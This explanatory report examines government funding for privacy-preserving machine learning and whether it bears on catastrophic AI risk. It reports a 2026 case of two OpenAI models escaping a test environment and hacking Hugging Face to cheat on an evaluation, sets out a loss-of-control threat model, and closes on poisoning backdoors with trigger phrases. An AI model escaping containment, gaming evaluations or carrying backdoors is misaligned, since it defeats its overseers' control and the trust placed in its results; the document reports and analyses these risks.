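# Privacy-preserving machine learning funding and its bearing on catastrophic AI risk

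## What privacy research protects and what catastrophic risk means

Privacy-preserving machine learning refers to methods for training or using AI models while limiting what anyone learns about the data. These methods are part of a wider group of tools, called privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), that let people use data without disclosing it. Hospitals, banks and statistical offices have an interest in these tools because their data is useful in bulk, but exposing individual records can harm people.

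Governments fund privacy research, often under the heading of "trustworthy AI", which also includes work on making AI systems safe. Many researchers and some governments worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Whether a privacy grant is relevant to that risk depends on what the privacy methods protect and what counts as a catastrophe.

### Training, weights and leaks

Most modern AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The weights start out more or less random, so the output is useless. During training, software feeds the model an example, compares its output with the right answer, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next word. According to *International AI Safety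 Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this first stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers then adjust the same weights in a second stage, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer.

A model stores what it learns in its weights, a file that people can copy. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers cannot recall the weights once they publish them. Publication also makes it easier for outsiders to remove the model's safeguards.

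Personal data can leak at several points. The most obvious leak can happen before any model exists, because ordinary training requires gathering the records in one place, where staff or intruders can read them. A finished model can leak too. Suppose a hospital trains one on its discharge letters. Most of what the model learns is general, such as how these letters are usually written and which drugs go with which disease. But training can also leave a particular letter recoverable from the model's weights, sometimes word for word, so that a stranger who types the opening line gets back the name and the diagnosis. A model can also reveal facts that were never in its data. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of guidance from the US standards agency, warns that AI can identify people by inference or infer private facts about them. For example, a model might guess from a customer's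 shopping habits that she is pregnant, even though no record contains that fact.

The leaked medical record is a fair example of all of these. A particular person is harmed because somebody learns a fact about them. The victim may lose a job or a marriage, and no one can make the fact secret again.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Researchers have no agreed threshold for "very large". California's legislators did pick one, in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, usually known as SB 53. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, the bar is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to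 property. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- a model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- a model evades the control of its developer or user.

The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes how California is still putting the act into practice. The threshold of fifty deaths is low compared with the outcomes some researchers have in mind, which extend to human extinction. The definition is also narrow in places. For example, the cyberattack clause would seem to exclude an attack in which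 a gang directs an AI hacking tool at every step, because humans are overseeing it. Still, the list is concrete enough to compare a privacy harm with each item.

Several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. How much this raises the real danger is disputed, and an attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Early trials, which compared people using AI with people using only the internet, found little or no benefit from AI, but the samples were small and the models are now old. A later trial found that AI helped substantially with harmless stand-in tasks. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons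 Risk*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) conclude with less hesitation that models can already guide a motivated user. On either view, the danger comes from scientific knowledge, which would remain in the training data even if a developer removed every patient's name. An attack could also harm people who have no record in any dataset.

A large cyberattack comes closer to a privacy harm, since attackers often steal personal data. By the end of 2025, criminals and groups with links to states were already using AI in their operations, mostly to speed up or scale up familiar methods, according to evidence collected by Bengio and colleagues. If such a group steals ten million medical records from an insurer, that is a privacy disaster, possibly a billion-dollar one. But the records come from the insurer's servers, so protecting personal data while training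 the AI model used in the attack would not prevent the theft. Privacy tools such as encryption can limit what an intruder without the key is able to read, but they don't stop the same intruder from switching off a power grid.

Loss of control is the catastrophic risk least like a leaked record. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system needs the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity, such as access to cloud computers. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is, and some consider it implausible. Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities. Then in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test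 environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation, as Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (2026).

That episode fell far short of a permanent loss of control. It was also outside SB 53's disclosure rules, and OpenAI has since asked California to extend the act to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). An escaped model does harm through its actions rather than by revealing private information such as a medical record. Even a model that leaks none of its training data could escape.

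### How privacy came to sit beside safety

One funding call can cover such different harms mostly because both fall under the label "trustworthy AI". NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "safe" and "privacy-enhanced". The other five are valid and reliable, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, and fair with harmful bias managed.

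"Safe" in this list has an ordinary engineering meaning, which NIST took from an international technical standard. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The definition doesn't distinguish harms by scale, so a delivery robot that breaks someone's ankle is unsafe, as is a model that helps to start a pandemic, although NIST does ask for the most urgent attention to risks of death or serious injury. "Privacy-enhanced" refers to norms and practices that protect people's autonomy, identity and dignity, with PETs as one means to that end. NIST, which is now revising the framework, treats safety and privacy as separate properties that can conflict with others on the list. For example, privacy techniques can make a model less accurate when data are sparse.

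The list codified language already common in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, an analysis of grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), traces that language through the national AI research plans of 2016 and 2019, which both made trustworthiness a crucial objective, to a 2023 revision that emphasized it more. During this period, the NSF set up a research institute for trustworthy AI and narrower programs on fairness and on safe learning systems. When the stated goal is trustworthiness as a whole, a proposal about patient records and one about dangerous failures both fit it.

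Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists followed the same logic when they tallied grants. They sorted the grants into interpretability, robustness and safety, fairness, and privacy, and counted all four as trustworthy AI. Even their "robustness/safety" group is only loosely related to catastrophic risk. Their example of a grant in that group is a project to stop an image-recognition model from learning spurious patterns.

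The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered privacy, along with bias, copyright and environmental effects. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped all four to focus on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving the broader concerns to other assessments such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Their choice of scope doesn't settle whether privacy research helps with the risks they kept.

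### Input privacy and output privacy

"Privacy" can mean two different guarantees, and a technique that provides one can violate the other. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues call them input privacy and output privacy in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). Input privacy means that someone can process information without seeing it. Output privacy means that whoever receives the result cannot work backward from it to the data. They compare this to sending a letter. The envelope provides input privacy because the postal service can carry the letter without reading it. The writer provides output privacy by choosing what to leave out, so that the recipient cannot deduce it from the letter.

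A system can have input privacy without output privacy, or the reverse. Suppose two colleagues compute their average salary with a flawless cryptographic protocol in which neither sees the other's figure. If the average is $60,000, the one who earns $50,000 can work out that the other earns $70,000, so the protocol gives perfect input privacy but no output privacy. A census office has the opposite arrangement. Its staff read every form but publish only figures too coarse or too noisy for anyone to trace to a household.

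The main techniques fall on one side or the other, and Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, place them like this:

- Differential privacy gives output privacy, by putting a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result.
- Federated learning gives input privacy of a sort: many data holders train one model together by sharing updates to it, while the records stay where they are.
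- Secure computation gives input privacy, by calculating on hidden inputs.

An organization can combine them, and often should, because the salary problem does not go away when the "result" is a trained model.

But someone who can't see the inputs or the computation behind an answer has little reason to believe it. Trask and colleagues therefore pair the two kinds of privacy with two kinds of verification, which check that the inputs came from the claimed source and that the computation ran as agreed. This matters for AI because an outside inspector may want to test a model whose owner refuses to hand over the weights. In theory, that is much the same problem as studying medical records that a hospital refuses to release.

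### Three ways a grant can bear on the risk

A privacy grant can reduce catastrophic risk directly, produce a tool that safety work later uses, make the risk worse, or do none of these. Because privacy harms and catastrophic harms overlap so little, "none" seems the right starting assumption. A grant that does none of these may still protect patients very well.

To reduce catastrophic risk directly, a privacy method must make weapons advice harder to extract, an attack less damaging, or a model easier to control. The encrypted records that leave an intruder with nothing are a modest example. A reasonable test is whether any of the three disasters on California's list would become less likely if every developer adopted the method.

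Funders are harder to credit for tools that safety work adopts later. Bluemke and colleagues argue that PETs could let outsiders examine a powerful model without receiving a copy of it, and they cite a precedent. PySyft is a software library written for federated learning. A joint project of Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand later chose it to let outside researchers audit the companies' recommender systems, the software that decides which posts people see. Recommender systems are very different from biological weapons, but a tool from privacy research did come to be used for oversight. How much credit the original funder deserves depends on whether safety researchers have used the tool, not just whether they could, and on whether they would have had it anyway. They might have, since banks also want secure computation.

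Privacy research could make things worse in at least two ways. First, it could help people conceal harmful activity. Trask and colleagues concede that some PETs could reduce accountability and leave societies more open to money laundering or voter manipulation. A method that protects patients' data may also let an AI developer hide its work from inspectors. Second, privacy research could advance AI capabilities. PETs exist largely to unlock data that owners would otherwise withhold, and more usable data can mean more capable models. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such side effects "capabilities externalities" and recommends that safety researchers report them alongside any gain in safety. The same concern applies to computing power. Federated learning resembles other methods for training a model across many separate sites. These methods help make AI projects less dependent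 on large central data centers, which Bengio and colleagues observe puts powerful systems within reach of groups with fewer resources.

One grant can do several of these things at once. A cryptographic method that lets an inspector check a model without seeing its weights may also let a developer train on data that no inspector can see. A funder who counts the grant as safety spending because of the first effect has to discount it for the second.

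## How much public money goes to privacy-preserving machine learning

The NSF does not report how much of its AI budget goes to privacy research, or even to trustworthy AI as a whole, so analysts at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) sorted a sample of grant abstracts by hand. Their count is rough and stops in 2022, but it includes ordinary research grants, which a list of special privacy programs would miss.

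### Sorting 500 abstracts

The analysts chose the NSF's computing directorate, CISE, because it funds most of the agency's AI research. They searched its award database for nine terms, including "machine learning", "computer vision" and "NLP", in each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022. Each year's search returned about 1,000 grants. The analysts kept the search broad to avoid missing relevant grants, so many of the results had nothing to do with AI.

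They then took a random sample of 100 grants from each year and used each grant's title and abstract to assign it a main research direction. Besides the four trustworthy AI directions, the options were capabilities (making AI better at its tasks), applications of AI in other fields, and "other", for grants that were not about AI. The analysts dropped the "other" grants and calculated each direction's share of the remaining money. Their example of a privacy grant is a new algorithm that lets a model learn a behavior without using private data.

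This method probably misses some relevant work. None of the nine search terms is about privacy or encryption, so the search would find a grant for computing on encrypted data only if the grant's record also mentioned AI. Abstracts can also omit aims stated in the full proposal, and FAS warns that the sorting relied heavily on individual judgment.

In most years, trustworthy AI received 10% to 15% of AI funding, with no clear trend. Including grants with trustworthy AI as a secondary aim raises the share to about 18% over the whole period. Robustness received about 6% a year, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Privacy's share, by contrast, grew from under 1% in 2018, the smallest of the four, to over 6% in 2022, the largest. The growth began around 2020, and FAS could not find the cause.

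FAS's summary of the same study gives slightly different numbers, with privacy rising from 0.1% to about 5%. The findings are also somewhat inconsistent. If the other three directions held steady at about 10% combined, six extra points of privacy should have raised the total from roughly 10% to 16%, but FAS found no such increase. Small samples can easily produce this kind of mismatch.

### What three grants can show

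FAS sampled 100 abstracts a year, but the shares are based only on those about AI. If half were about AI and all grants were the same size, three privacy grants out of 50 would make up 6%.

Three privacy grants in a sample of 50 are too few to estimate the national share precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3% to 16.5%. If the true share were 1.3%, a sample of 50 would contain three or more privacy grants only 2.5% of the time. If it were 16.5%, a sample that size would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

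Now suppose the 2018 sample also held 50 AI grants and none of them concerned privacy. The interval for that year runs from zero to 7.1%, so it overlaps heavily with the one for 2022. The apparent rise could be luck. If the two samples held three privacy grants between them and the true share had never changed, all three would land in the 2022 sample with probability

(50 × 49 × 48) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.12,

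or about one time in eight. Few statisticians would call that strong evidence of growth.

The real uncertainty is larger, because FAS measured money and grants vary in size. One average grant among 50 would make up 2% of the funds. To get 0.1%, the figure in the FAS summary for the start of the period, the sample would need about one grant a twentieth of the average size. One large award to a research center could account for most of a 6% share in a single year. Still, FAS had five years of data and saw the growth take hold from about 2020, which is better evidence than a comparison of the first and last years alone. A rise is plausible, but its size is unknown.

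The dollar amount is equally uncertain. FAS put the NSF's total AI research funding at nearly $800 million a year. Six percent of that is $48 million, and the interval above gives a range of about $10 million to $130 million. These figures assume that the rest of the NSF spends on privacy at the same rate as the computing directorate, which seems generous. "Some tens of millions of dollars a year" is a fair estimate for 2022.

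### A program built for privacy

In June 2024 the NSF opened a call devoted to the subject. According to NSF's *Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice (PDaSP)* (2024), the agency expected to spend $23 million on as many as 26 projects. It wanted tools that people could soon use, and it required applicants to explain why their work was not basic research. The call had three tracks:

- Track 1, for maturing a single technology or a combination of technologies, offered $500,000 to $1 million over up to two years.
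- Track 2, for complete systems in a particular setting such as health care or transportation, offered $1 million to $1.5 million over up to three years.
- Track 3, for easy-to-use tools and for testbeds where people can compare methods, offered $500,000 to $1.5 million over up to three years.

Some of the money came from companies. Intel offered funds, mainly for Track 2, and access to machines that run its secure enclaves. These are protected areas of a chip that hide the data they process. Intel sells those chips, so it had a commercial interest in the research. The other industry partner was VMware, a software company now owned by Broadcom. The Federal Highway Administration also offered to share the cost of projects that protect the privacy of drivers and pedestrians in traffic studies.

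The NSF eventually announced $10.4 million over three years, or about $3.5 million a year, for ten teams. It had planned to fund more than twice as many projects with more than twice as much money. Going by the FAS estimate, this dedicated program is a small part of what the NSF spends on privacy, and counting only programs with "privacy" in the title will miss most of the total.

USC Information Sciences Institute's *Projects* (2025) lists the winners:

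| Track | Institutions | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIT | Cheaper secure computation for collecting, analyzing and querying personal data |
| 1 | Illinois; UC Irvine | Secure computation for systems that detect network intruders |
| 2 | Washington; Connecticut; Illinois Tech; Iowa State | Sharing transportation data |
| 2 | Yale | Analyzing confidential genomes |
| 2 | Vanderbilt; Washington University; Virginia Tech | Auditing models for privacy violations |
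| 2 | Pennsylvania | Answering questions from several organizations' records without pooling them |
| 3 | Cornell | Federated learning on dairy farms |
| 3 | UMass Amherst; Virginia Tech; Minnesota | FLTest, a testbed for federated learning |
| 3 | Harvard | Differentially private machine learning with OpenDP, a software project |
| 3 | Southern California | TEPPIT, a testbed for comparing privacy technologies |

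None of the ten projects is designed to prevent an AI catastrophe. The intrusion detection project comes closest to having a direct effect, since better detection could limit the damage from some cyberattacks, whether or not an AI carries them out.

Two other projects work on techniques that safety researchers might borrow. The auditing team plans to attack medical models to see whether they reveal whose data trained them, then certify the models' privacy and repair any leaks. One repair method is machine unlearning, which here means removing the influence of patients' records. This differs from making a model forget how to build a weapon. The NSF record shows $400,000 for this project, but that is only Virginia Tech's share. Another NSF record shows $760,000 for the secure computation project, which includes training recommender systems, clustering algorithms and decision trees on encrypted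 data. These models are all far simpler than the systems that worry safety researchers.

The testbeds are the largest awards with a known total. FLTest received $1.1 million across its three universities, according to the University of Minnesota's *Ali Anwar Leads 3-Year $1.1M NSF Grant for Privacy Preservation Systems* (2026). It will run simulated privacy attacks on federated learning systems and look for configuration mistakes. TEPPIT received just over $1 million, according to Gruet's *From Cancer Research to Smart Cities*, and its team also coordinates the other nine projects. TEPPIT addresses a real problem, since a hospital that wants to use one of these methods often can't tell how much protection it will get or how much accuracy it will lose.

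The wording of a grant can reveal little about the work it funds, as the dairy project shows. Besides training models across farms, the Cornell team will adapt large language models through "federated instruction tuning and value alignment", according to the abstract in a USDA database. Many safety researchers also use "value alignment" to mean the problem of making a powerful AI pursue what people want, so a search of grants for that phrase would turn up this project, which includes an assistant for dairy farmers.

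### The order that disappeared

The NSF tied its call to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The order directed the NSF to prioritize research that would help federal agencies adopt PETs, and to help provide places to test them. This is the clearest case of privacy research being funded in the name of AI safety.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) records. By then the deadline for proposals had passed, and the NSF went ahead with a smaller program. The FLTest and auditing grants, for example, began in October 2025. When the NSF announced the ten awards, it did not mention the order. It emphasized American leadership in AI and included national security and biotechnology among the uses. The program kept the techniques in the original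 call after losing its safety rationale, so it probably did not depend much on that rationale.

The same announcement calls the $10.4 million an "inaugural" investment, which suggests that the agency intended to invest more. The NSF has since archived the call, but the existing grants continue, several of them until September 2028.

It is harder to tell how much other federal money goes to privacy-preserving machine learning. NSF announced $25.4 million in awards from an older program, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, but that sum covers both cybersecurity and privacy. The Department of Energy is funding a project on federated learning for science, which began in October 2024. AI4S-PPFL's *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Science* describes the project's aim as training large foundation models, the general-purpose kind behind chatbots, across many sites while keeping data confidential.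 This grant could plausibly add a little to catastrophic risk, since it may make data available for more capable models.

### Europe's calls

The European Union pays for much of the same research through Horizon Europe, its main research program, but mostly as cybersecurity. Two calls have clear budgets:

- In 2023 the EU offered €15.7 million for privacy-preserving technologies and digital identity, with €2 million to €4 million for each project, according to EuroAccess' *Privacy-preserving and identity management technologies*.
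- In 2025 it offered €11 million for PETs, with €3 million to €4 million for each project, according to a German government sheet, NKCS's *Technologien zur Verbesserung der Privatsphäre* (2025).

The 2023 call also covers systems that let people control their digital identities, which have little to do with machine learning. The 2025 call covers computing on encrypted data, anonymous signatures and similar tools, and asks for versions that will withstand attacks by quantum computers. In both calls, AI is one use among several. Together, then, they put at most €26.7 million into privacy-preserving machine learning, and probably much less.

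An earlier call, in 2021, was closer to the subject because it sought ways for organizations in different European countries to compute together on personal data without moving it. Universidad Rey Juan Carlos' *Scalable privacy-preserving technologies for cross-border federated computation in Europe involving personal data* (2021) lists expected funding of €3 million to €5 million per project. One of the resulting projects, TRUMPET, addresses weaknesses in federated learning. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, outsiders may be able to identify people from the updates that participants share, so the team is developing stronger protection and testing it on a platform for researchers.

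Some budgets can't be used to estimate spending on privacy-preserving machine learning because they also cover other work. Another 2021 call had €52 million for "compliance, privacy preservation, green and responsible data operations" (Ideal-ist, 2021). That money could go to a privacy project or to one that cuts the energy used in data processing.

Privacy spending is harder to estimate for ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, because privacy-preserving techniques were one of its three research programs, alongside technical robustness and safety, and human oversight. The network linked universities and companies from September 2022 to August 2026 with a budget of €7.4 million, according to University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project*. Computer Vision Center's *European Research Network of Excellence “ELSA” Extended until August 2026* (2025) reports that the end date includes an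 extra year the European Commission granted in 2025. An even split among the programs would put about €2.5 million toward privacy, though the real division may have been quite different.

The network's planned uses were health, autonomous driving, robotics, cybersecurity, multimedia and document processing, so its name alone is weak grounds for counting all €7.4 million as AI safety funding. The work on robustness and human oversight may well carry over to more dangerous systems, but it is harder to see how the third of its work on privacy would.

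### Prizes, spies and a change of name

The UK and US governments ran a joint contest for ways to train AI on sensitive data without revealing it. Potomac Officers Club's *Winners Selected for UK-US Privacy Tech Development Contest* reports a total prize pool of $1.6 million. The American half was worth up to $800,000, according to DrivenData's *Competition Rules*. In the first phase, 12 of 76 papers won a combined $157,000. Finalists then built working federated learning systems, either to spot financial crime or to forecast who would be infected in a pandemic, and independent teams tried to extract private data from those systems.

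The organizers presented the contest as part of a series on "democracy-affirming technologies". So within a few years, governments had funded federated learning as trustworthy AI, cybersecurity, support for democracy and a boost to national competitiveness.

American defense and intelligence agencies fund research on computing with hidden data. DPRIVE, a program run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded special chips to speed up computing on encrypted data. DARPA's SIEVE program supported zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. IARPA, DARPA's counterpart for the intelligence services, ran a program called HECTOR to make encrypted computation more efficient and easier to program. IARPA's budget is classified, so its spending can't be determined from public figures. DARPA mostly pays through contracts with companies and universities,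 which are hard to compare with grant calls. Leaving these programs out of a count of public funding matters because SIEVE is closer to checking what an AI developer has done than most of the civilian grants are.

Singapore went furthest in connecting privacy work to AI safety. In 2022 it put S$50 million into the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, whose work included PETs and other technologies for trusting data and AI. In 2024 the government named the center its national AI safety institute, adding work on testing and evaluating AI models, which is much nearer to catastrophic risk. But the government committed the S$50 million before the center took on this role, and for a broader purpose.

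### Who paid for the landmark papers

Grant totals measure how much governments spent. To judge what that money achieved, it helps to look at who produced the results that later researchers rely on. Google produced several of the most important ones.

The standard method for training neural networks with differential privacy comes from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), which made the method practical for deep networks. Abadi and colleagues did the work at Google, building on academic research. Two Microsoft researchers and two academics in Israel had introduced differential privacy in 2006, and in 2013 Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate, at academic institutions in San Diego and Chicago, published a private version of the procedure used to train most neural networks. Public grants pay for much research at such institutions, so governments can claim some credit for the groundwork.

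Federated averaging, the basic method for federated learning, owes even less to public money. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan et al., 2017), which introduced it, has five authors, all of whom worked at Google. The company had a commercial motive, since it wanted to improve phone software with data that users would not want to upload.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), in which Carlini and colleagues recovered personal details and other text from OpenAI's GPT-2, had more mixed origins. Its twelve authors came from Google, OpenAI, Apple and four American universities. According to the acknowledgements, one NSF grant supported one of the twelve, Florian Tramèr, then at Stanford. Public money therefore contributed to a paper that changed how people think about language models, though the company researchers might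 have found much the same thing without it.

Public institutions have contributed most to proofs about training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) proposed that developers keep a record of the training process, so that a checker can repeat parts of it and confirm that the developers did the work. The researchers were at the University of Toronto, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI center with government and corporate funding. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) showed how a developer could prove that it trained a model correctly without revealing the model or the data. Abbaszadeh and colleagues were based at universities in Maryland and Hong Kong, though one of them also worked for Google.

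A researcher's affiliation is an imperfect guide to who funded the work, since university researchers take corporate gifts and public grants paid for the education of many people at Google. Still, the pattern makes sense, because companies that hold a lot of personal data have a reason to pay for ways to use it safely. They have less reason to pay for ways to let outsiders check their training runs, so a government grant for that work is more likely to produce something that would not otherwise exist.

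## Differential privacy: what it guarantees and what it leaves untouched

If a hospital trains a model with differential privacy, the training would have been nearly as likely to produce the same model if any one patient's record had been left out. This guarantee is a mathematical property of the training procedure, so it holds whatever an attacker later does with the model. But it covers one record at a time, and most of the dangers on California's list don't come from a single record.

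### The definition

Let M be a training procedure and D its dataset. M has to involve some chance, so that two runs on the same data can give different models. Let D′ be a neighboring dataset, which differs from D by one record. Let S be any set of possible models, such as all those that correctly complete "Anna Lind was diagnosed with". Then M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbors and every S,

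Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Pr is the probability over the random choices inside M, and e is about 2.718. ε (epsilon) caps the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0 they must be equal, so the model can learn nothing from anyone. At ε = 0.1 one record can raise the chance of an outcome by at most about 11%, at ε = 2 by a factor of 7.4, and at ε = 8 by a factor of nearly 3,000. Suppose that, without Anna Lind's letter, training has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that names her rare disease. With ε = 2, adding the letter can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ.

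The number δ (delta) is roughly the chance that the ε limit fails. It has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a procedure that published one randomly chosen patient's whole letter could count as differentially private. Together, ε and δ make up the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection.

The guarantee also holds whatever people later do to the model, as long as they don't use the original data again. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states this property alongside the definition. A developer can therefore publish the weights without weakening the protection, which is not true of a chatbot's trained refusals.

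### Training with noise

The usual algorithm, the one in Google's 2016 paper, is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Like ordinary training, it relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how to change each weight to reduce the error on an example. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, writes one step as

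θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − η · (Σ clip(gradient of each sampled example, L) + ξᵢ),

where θ is the full set of weights, η is the step size and ξ is random noise. In practice, the software does this:

1. It draws a batch, including each example with a small fixed probability q.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch. Ordinary training only needs the average.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length is more than L, the software shrinks it to L. An odd letter that would have pulled the weights five times too hard gets cut to a fifth.
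4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds noise to every number in the sum. The noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σL.
5. It updates the weights and adds the step's privacy cost to a running total.

The simplest way to compute that total is to add up the ε of every step, but this greatly overstates the loss. Modern accounting software tracks the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss and gives a much smaller total. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a library that combines these parts with tools for auditing the result.

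The noise hides any one person's data but preserves patterns shared by many examples, as a rough comparison shows. Google's largest private model used σ ≈ 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 examples. One example can push the weights in a given direction by at most L, which is about the size of the noise in that direction. If 100,000 examples in the batch agree, they can push by up to 100,000L, and the noise hardly matters. The noise still makes the model worse, because it affects all the weights at once and obscures weaker patterns.

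### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. It has one billion weights, which is small for a language model. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025), describes it as the largest open-weight language model at the time to be trained with differential privacy from start to finish. The team trained it on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, using the same 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) as for an earlier model trained without differential privacy.

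VaultGemma's privacy budget is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is strict for a language model. However, the guarantee defines a "record" as a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words. A long document fills several sequences, and the team's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counting as a separate record. Someone whose name appears on fifty web pages therefore gets much weaker protection than ε = 2 suggests. Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge in *VaultGemma*, the blog post that announced the model, that protecting each user would be better where developers can tell whose data is whose.

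The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a recent Google model of the same size, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, which is somewhat larger. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1B) | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
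| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers estimate the gap at about five years of progress. It is widest on trivia, where a model has to recall facts that may appear in few documents.

In return, the team found no memorization. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when they allowed small differences. Every non-private Gemma model they tested reproduced some of its training text.

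No larger privately pretrained model seems to have followed in 2026. Some researchers have instead applied differential privacy only to fine-tuning, a later stage of training that takes much less compute. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, does this for a model that suggests code to programmers. This protects the programmers' private code but not the pretraining data, some of which the model may already have memorized.

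Later tests also found a problem that the benchmarks had not measured directly. VaultGemma made up claims where it had failed to learn the facts, rather than just leaving them out. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, against about 50% for the non-private Gemma models. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, though its training ended before any of those articles existed.

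### Weapons knowledge and other shared facts

In a textbook example of what differential privacy deliberately permits, a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then raises the premiums of a woman who smokes. The study has harmed her, but it would have reached the same conclusion without her record. Differential privacy doesn't protect her from this harm, and it shouldn't, because a method that blocked the conclusion would make medical research pointless.

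The same reasoning applies to dangerous knowledge, because the definition doesn't depend on what the records are about. If thousands of papers and textbooks explain how to grow bacteria, a private model can learn the methods the same way it learns grammar. Sinha and McKenna similarly write that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in a single sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many.

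Differential privacy may help keep a model from learning rare dangerous facts. If one obscure web page gave the missing step in making a nerve agent, private training would keep the model from learning much from it even if the developer never noticed the page, whereas a filter can only remove pages it identifies as dangerous. But the protection weakens with each additional training sequence that contains the information, so the page would have to be short and not widely copied. The guarantee also doesn't cover a page that a user pastes into the prompt or that the model finds through search.

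Private training may block more learning than the definition of differential privacy requires. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on made-up facts, repeating some of them up to 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. With ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, including those it saw 900 times. A privately trained model might also miss a good deal of weapons knowledge, but this experiment is limited evidence for that because it used a small model and only thirty facts. With more data and larger batches, developers can get the same ε with less noise relative to the signal, and VaultGemma learned some trivia at ε = 2.

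If every developer adopted private training and fell back five years in capability, their models would be less useful to a bioterrorist. A limit on computing power would do the same, and few developers would accept either voluntarily. This accidental safety benefit is also an odd reason to fund privacy research, because researchers are trying to close the performance gap between private and ordinary training, and the benefit would disappear if they succeeded.

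The guarantee has even less to do with loss of control. A model's ability to find a software flaw, or its tendency to cheat on a test, does not have to come from any particular record. Developers also build such abilities in later stages of training, by rewarding success at tasks. They could apply differential privacy there too, but it would limit the influence of each individual example, and the model could still learn behavior that many examples share.

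### Poisoned training data

The best case for a direct safety benefit is defense against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. The attacker can use these to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. For example, a model might refuse to help with a pathogen until someone types the phrase. Ordinary tests would probably miss this because the testers don't know what to type. Differential privacy ought to help because it limits the influence of an attacker's web page just as it limits the influence of a patient's letter.

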